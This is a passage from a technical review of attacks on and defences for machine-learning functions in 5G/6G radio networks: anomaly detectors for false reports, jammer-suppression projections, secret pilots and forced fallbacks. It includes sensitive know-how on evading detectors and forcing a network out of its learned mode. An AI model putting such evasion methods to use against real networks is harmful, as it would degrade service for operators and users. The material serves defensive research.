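False reports are a different problem, because the detector can compare them with other reports. Aizikovich and colleagues built a detector called MARRS to catch the dishonest cell in their O-RAN simulation. It gives each cell an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. The autoencoder trains only on honest reports, so it should rebuild false ones badly. A second autoencoder also receives the other cells' compressed reports, which helps it catch a report that looks normal alone but does not fit with the others. MARRS raises an alarm when the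 rebuilding error exceeds a threshold.

In the simulation, MARRS had an accuracy of 99.2 percent and an F1 score of 0.978, which together imply that about 18 percent of the test cases were malicious. The share would presumably be far lower in a real network. If one report in 10,000 were false, and half of MARRS's errors in the test were false alarms, an operator would get about 50 false alarms for every real one. A cell that knew the autoencoders could also try to avoid detection by searching for false reports that they reconstruct well.

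### Comparing several records of one device

A base station already records the strength and timing of each phone's signal, the phone's reports, and the subcarriers it has assigned. Ganiuly and colleagues tested whether these records still agree when a connected device misbehaves. For example, uplink energy should appear only on assigned subcarriers, and a stronger signal should normally come with a better channel quality report. Their station measured the signal every 50 milliseconds and logged its scheduling every 100 milliseconds.

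The dataset contains five recordings of normal operation and 21 of manipulated transmissions, each lasting three to six minutes. The table gives the share of samples in which the records contradicted each other.

| Manipulation | Contradictory samples |
|---|---|
| None | Under 1% |
| 2 dB of extra power | 9–12% |
| 4 dB of extra power | 18–24% |
| Timing drift of 0.4 steps a minute | 11–14% |
| Timing drift of 0.9 steps a minute | Up to 35–41% after six minutes |
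| Unassigned bursts, 2.5% of the time | 17–21% |
| Unassigned bursts, 5% of the time | 48–53% |

In most cases, no single record looked alarming. For instance, with 4 dB of extra power, few blocks failed and the channel quality report rose by less than half a step. Comparing the records therefore revealed something that a separate threshold on each record would have missed.

Ganiuly and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold or measure how often it would flag a legitimate phone, so these percentages are not detection rates. They also kept the devices still and shielded the room from outside interference. Movement would make the timing check much harder. At their subcarrier spacing, one standard timing step corresponds to about 39 m of distance, so the faster drift resembles a phone moving away at 35 m a minute, less than half walking pace. For the unassigned bursts, they also used a separate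 spectrum monitor, which ordinary stations may not have.

The device in this experiment did not try to hide. A dishonest phone that transmits too strongly could also report a better channel, so that the two numbers match.

The station has even less to compare when the attacker never joins the network, because the attacker's transmitter has no assigned power, timing record or channel reports. If it transmits on another user's subcarriers, as RAFA does, its energy arrives where a signal is expected. Any contradiction would appear in the victim's records, and the operator might suspect the victim's phone. Downlink pilot injection is also hard to detect from the station, because the phone accurately reports a measurement that the attacker has corrupted.

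### Removing a signal by its direction

Even a transmitter without records has a location, and a station with several antennas can use this. Suppose the user's signal $x$ arrives equally at two antennas, while the attacker's signal $z$ arrives a quarter of a cycle ahead at the second. Leaving noise aside, the antennas receive

$$y_1=x+z,\qquad y_2=x+jz$$

The station multiplies the first by $j$ and subtracts it from the second:

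$$y_2-j\,y_1=(1-j)\,x$$

The attacker's signal disappears, whatever its waveform or power, but the station loses half of the signal-to-noise ratio that the two antennas could achieve together. The loss rises steeply when the attacker's channel resembles the user's. If the attacker's signal arrived at strengths 1 and 0.9 with no phase difference, the station would have to compute $y_2-0.9\,y_1=0.1x$, and would lose almost 26 dB.

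With more antennas, the station multiplies the received signal by the matrix

$$\mathbf{P}=\mathbf{I}-\frac{\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^{\dagger}}{\|\mathbf{g}\|^2}$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the attacker's channel and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. This removes everything that lies along $\mathbf{g}$. If the user's channel is unrelated to the attacker's, the loss is on average one part in 64 for a station with 64 antennas, or less than 0.1 dB.

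The difficulty is finding $\mathbf{g}$. The usual method is to silence all the users briefly and measure what still arrives, but an attacker who knows the schedule can stay silent too. Marti and Studer (2025), in *Joint Jammer Mitigation and Data Detection*, avoid the silent period by estimating the attacker's direction and the users' data together:

$$\min_{\mathbf{P},\,\mathbf{S}}\;\big\|\mathbf{P}(\mathbf{Y}-\mathbf{H}\mathbf{S})\big\|^2$$

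Here $\mathbf{Y}$ is everything received in one frame, $\mathbf{H}$ is the estimated channel of the users, and $\mathbf{S}$ is a guess at their symbols. If the guess is right, subtracting the users' signals leaves only the attacker's signal and noise, and a single projection removes the attacker's signal. Errors from a wrong guess usually point in other directions, so they remain after the projection. The algorithm alternates between improving the guess and improving the direction it projects out.

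Marti and Studer simulated a station with 32 antennas and 16 users, and a jammer whose signal arrived 1,000 times as strong as the average user's. Against a one-antenna jammer that transmitted all the time, only during the data or only during the pilots, the algorithms performed almost as well as a receiver given the jammer's exact channel. Methods that relied on a silent period failed against jammers that did not transmit during it. The hardest cases were a jammer that hit a single symbol per frame and jammers with four antennas that kept changing direction. In those cases, the bit error rate still fell below 1 percent on links with little noise, but some errors remained however low the noise was. The algorithms also have to be given the number of antennas the jammer uses.

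Elmiger, Stuber and colleagues (2025) built a chip that runs a related algorithm, a receiver for one user and eight antennas described in *A 0.32 mm² 100 Mb/s 223 mW ASIC in 22FDX*. They compared error rates, again with a jammer 1,000 times as strong as the user. A receiver without suppression always got at least 10 percent of bits wrong, while the new design got less than 1 percent wrong when noise was low. The chip processes 100 megabits per second and uses about 2.2 nanojoules per bit. A comparable design without jammer suppression, which nobody has manufactured, would use about 0.04 nanojoules per bit.

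The simulated jammers sent random noise, but the projection would remove a crafted waveform from the same direction just as well. The weakness of crafted signals matters more, because a perturbation near the noise level does not reveal its direction as clearly as a strong jammer does. Marti and Studer (2024), in *Universal MIMO Jammer Mitigation*, prove that for constant one-antenna jammers, the interference left after the projection stays below a certain multiple of the noise power with high probability. This multiple is always more than 12, so a perturbation as strong as the noise would meet the limit even if the station removed none of it. Averaging over more symbols would help to locate a weak attacker, as long as its channel stays the same.

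An attacker can also make its signal seem to come from several directions. OFDM transmitters start each symbol with a cyclic prefix, a copy of the symbol's end that absorbs echoes. Marti and Studer (2023) prove in *Single-Antenna Jammers in MIMO-OFDM Can Resemble Multi-Antenna Jammers* that a jammer with one antenna can look like several by leaving out the prefix. If its signal reaches the station with $L$ different delays, the interference on each subcarrier can span up to $L$ directions, and the station loses one spatial dimension for each direction it removes. Four delays could therefore leave a station with four antennas no dimensions for its users' signals, while a station with 64 antennas would still have 60. RAFA in its present form would not have this effect, because each of its back-to-back copies acts as the prefix of the next.

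A signal's direction does not help against a false report, and a phone with a single antenna cannot use direction to suppress a signal. The phone in the simulation of downlink pilot injection had only one antenna.

### Pilots that an attacker cannot predict

The station can separate two transmitters only if something distinguishes the legitimate one. Marti and Studer prove in the 2025 paper that a single-antenna attacker who knows one user's pilots and the modulation can almost always defeat their joint method. If the pilot sequence is random and the attacker does not know it, the method's guarantee holds again, and its chance of failure roughly halves with each additional data symbol.

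Secret pilots also make perturbations harder to craft. If the pilot is $p$ and the attacker sends $z$, the error in a simple channel estimate is $gz/p$. When $p$ has a random phase on every subcarrier, so does the error, which turns the attacker's shaped pattern into something close to noise but doesn't reduce its power. Even if secrecy reduced the crafted signal of Zhai and colleagues to noise aimed at the phone, the station's channel reconstruction would still have over four times its normal error.

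Choosing pilots at random from a short public list may not be enough protection. In Zhai and colleagues' model, the pilots come from a known library, and their generator uses the chosen sequence only to set the perturbation's power. An attacker would not need to know which sequence comes next if the perturbation worked on average across the whole library.

Marti and Studer's 2024 method, called MASH, hides the whole transmission instead of just the pilots. In a very small version, a phone sends one symbol $s$ over two time slots as $0.6s$ and $0.8s$, where 0.6 and 0.8 come from a secret that it shares with the station. The station computes two combinations of what it receives:

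$$0.6\,y_1+0.8\,y_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\,y_1-0.6\,y_2$$

The first combination contains the user's symbol. In the second, the user's contributions cancel, leaving only noise and any other transmitter's signal. An attacker who sends in just one of the two slots still appears in the second combination, where the station can measure the attacker's direction. To avoid appearing there, the attacker would have to send in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, which it doesn't know. The full method mixes a long frame in this way and needs at least one spare time slot for every direction from which interference arrives. In simulations, it worked against a range of jammers.

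These methods would be hard to put into a standard that phones and stations from many manufacturers share. Both sides would have to derive the same secret sequence and apply it at the same moment. MASH also changes the transmitted waveform, so an operator could not add it by changing only the station. For the uplink, Marti and Studer provide for each phone to share its own secret with the station. Downlink pilots, however, often serve many phones at once. All of those phones would need the secret, so an attacker with an ordinary subscription would have it too.

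Some signals have to stay public because a phone must find the station before the two can agree on a key. *DoSQ* (2026) points out that every 5G phone has the first synchronisation sequence built in, so changing it would stop phones from connecting. The paper instead suggests moving the signal between eight frequency positions and different times, in an order set by a key. An observer could still find the signal, but the paper estimates that doing so in real time would take about ten million times as much work. *Security Analysis of 5G NR Device-to-Device Sidelink Communications* (2025) considers cryptographic authentication for the synchronisation signals that devices send to each other. Even a short authentication code would need extra computation on both devices, and the receiver would have to check it within milliseconds.

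### Limiting the damage

A station can run a conventional algorithm beside the neural network and compare the results. Suppose a perturbation has 10 percent of the pilot's power at the receiver, so that the simple conventional estimate is wrong by 10 percent of the channel's power. If the neural network's estimate is wrong by 60 percent, the two differ clearly, and the station can use the conventional one. If both estimates have the same 10 percent error, they agree, and the comparison does not reveal the error. The comparison therefore limits the extra damage caused by the neural network, but not the damage to the shared input. FIRE seems to have passed on the error in its input without amplifying it, so such a check would probably not have stopped RAFA.

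An informed attacker would keep the difference between the neural network's result and the conventional algorithm's just below the threshold. The designer has to allow some difference, since a network that always agreed with the algorithm would be pointless. Comparisons with other data are stronger checks. For example, after decoding a block, the station knows which data symbols the phone sent and can use them as additional pilots. An attacker who disturbed only the real pilots would then cause a mismatch.

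When many users influence one decision, the base station can limit the effect of each, for example by using the median of their reports instead of the average. If nine phones report a signal strength of −90 dBm and a tenth falsely reports −50 dBm, the average rises by 4 dB, but the median stays at −90 dBm. This works only while most users are honest, because enough false reports would also move the median.

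Limits on single numbers can miss an attack that depends on how reports interact. In the earlier example of false beamforming reports, the victim reported $(1,0)$ and the attacker reported $(0,0.1)$ to make the access point send the attacker's signal ten times as strongly. Rescaling every report to length 1 would undo this lie, but the attacker could then report $(0.995, 0.1)$, which has length 1 and points almost the same way as the victim's report. The access point would again need very large weights to separate the two users. With the victim's true channel of $(1, 0.05)$, the attacker's signal would reach the victim as strongly as the victim's own. A better limit is to refuse to serve two users together when their reported directions are nearly the same. The attacker could still keep the victim from sharing its time slot, but could no longer ruin the victim's reception this way.

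Sagduyu and colleagues propose limiting what an attacker can learn by watching when a station transmits. The station deliberately makes a few wrong decisions, choosing those that would most mislead the attacker's copy of the station's model. Each wrong decision lowers the station's performance somewhat. The method does nothing against attackers who train their copy on other data, as the attackers in RAFA did.

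### Would monitoring for ordinary faults notice an attack?

3GPP already expects learned functions to fail sometimes, for example when a phone moves into surroundings unlike those in the training data. According to Lin, Release 19 lets a phone report whether a learned function for beam management, channel prediction or positioning is applicable under a given configuration. It also lets the network monitor the function, deactivate it and return to conventional operation.

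For 6G, Lin proposes a common procedure with explicit rules and illustrates it with a phone whose neural receiver needs fewer pilots than usual. The phone regularly reports its confidence that it will decode the next blocks at the first attempt. The station returns to the normal number of pilots after one report of low confidence, after several consecutive reports of medium confidence, or when its own monitoring finds a fault. It tries the reduced number again only after a series of high-confidence reports. The phone can request the change, but the station decides. 3GPP has not adopted this candidate design, and Lin does not discuss attackers.

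Monitoring of this kind would detect an attack that makes many blocks fail, because failed blocks count as a fault whatever their cause. It could miss an attack that mainly slows the connection. Link adaptation usually aims for a fixed share of failed blocks, often 10 percent, and sends fewer bits per symbol when more blocks fail. The share then returns to normal, and only the data rate stays low. The attack on silent pilots also left a phone with a slow connection but few errors.

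The confidence reports could also be wrong under attack. Lin suggests testing whether they stay accurate in unfamiliar conditions, using different channels and noise levels, with a limit on how often a phone may wrongly report high confidence. But random tests are unlikely to include the rare inputs an attacker searches for, on which a model is both wrong and confident. A manufacturer could add crafted signals to the tests, but would again have to guess what the attacker can do.

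Even when monitoring detects a problem, falling back to the ordinary codebook may not help, because under downlink pilot injection the phone would still report a corrupted measurement.

### Can an attacker force the fallback?

An attacker who cannot mislead a model might still be able to get it switched off. Suppose, as in Lin's example, that the station waits for ten good reports in a row before it returns to the learned mode. This rule is meant to stop the station from switching back and forth, but it also helps an attacker. Spoiling every tenth report keeps the phone in the conventional mode permanently, and the attacker transmits only a tenth of the time.

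The damage is limited because the victim still gets conventional service. For learned link adaptation, the loss would be roughly the 10 percent gain that operators report. The loss would be larger if an operator had come to depend on the learned function, for example by filling the capacity freed by using fewer pilots. An operator can also apply the fallback to each phone separately, so that a dishonest phone that requests it slows down only itself.

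Experiments on conventional functions show that an attacker can turn a safeguard against other users. A base station detects phones trying to connect by using a threshold that it adjusts to the noise. *Jamming Attacks on the Random Access Channel in 5G and B5G Networks* (2026) describes a testbed with a modified device and a commercial Samsung phone. The modified device repeatedly sent the opening signal of a connection attempt, so the station raised its threshold and then failed to detect the Samsung phone.

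Fallbacks against jamming involve a similar risk. *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (2026) describes a controller application that reacts to jamming by ignoring the phone's channel reports and using a fixed modulation and coding setting. Its laboratory test imitates the jammer with added noise. In the earlier testbed from *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025), the application chose the lowest setting it had observed under jamming. With this rule, 95 percent of packets made the round trip within about 56 milliseconds, whether the jammer ran continuously or switched on and off. A fixed setting also removes the effect of false channel reports, but an attacker who jams briefly could leave the victim at the lowest rate for as long as the application keeps the setting.

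### Standards and official guidance

According to Lin, 3GPP's TS 28.105 specifies how an operator manages a model, including its training, testing, deployment, monitoring, updates and withdrawal. An operator can use these functions to test models against crafted signals, but they do not authenticate the pilots and channel reports that a model takes as input. Positioning has the same gap. *Network-Centric Anomaly Filtering and Spoofer localization for 5G-NR Localization in LAWNs* (2025) notes that 5G protects the messages that coordinate a position measurement but neither encrypts nor authenticates the pilots that phones measure.

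The O-RAN Alliance's security group, Working Group 11, maintains a threat model and risk assessment, which reached version 6.0 in 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, published *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls* as TS 104 104 in June 2025. Aizikovich and colleagues describe a study that used Working Group 11's threat model to test denial-of-service and performance attacks on the interfaces between O-RAN components. An untrusted phone's radio signal enters the network before reaching those interfaces. Habler and colleagues did include dishonest phones in their threat analysis, which they based on a risk-assessment scheme from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
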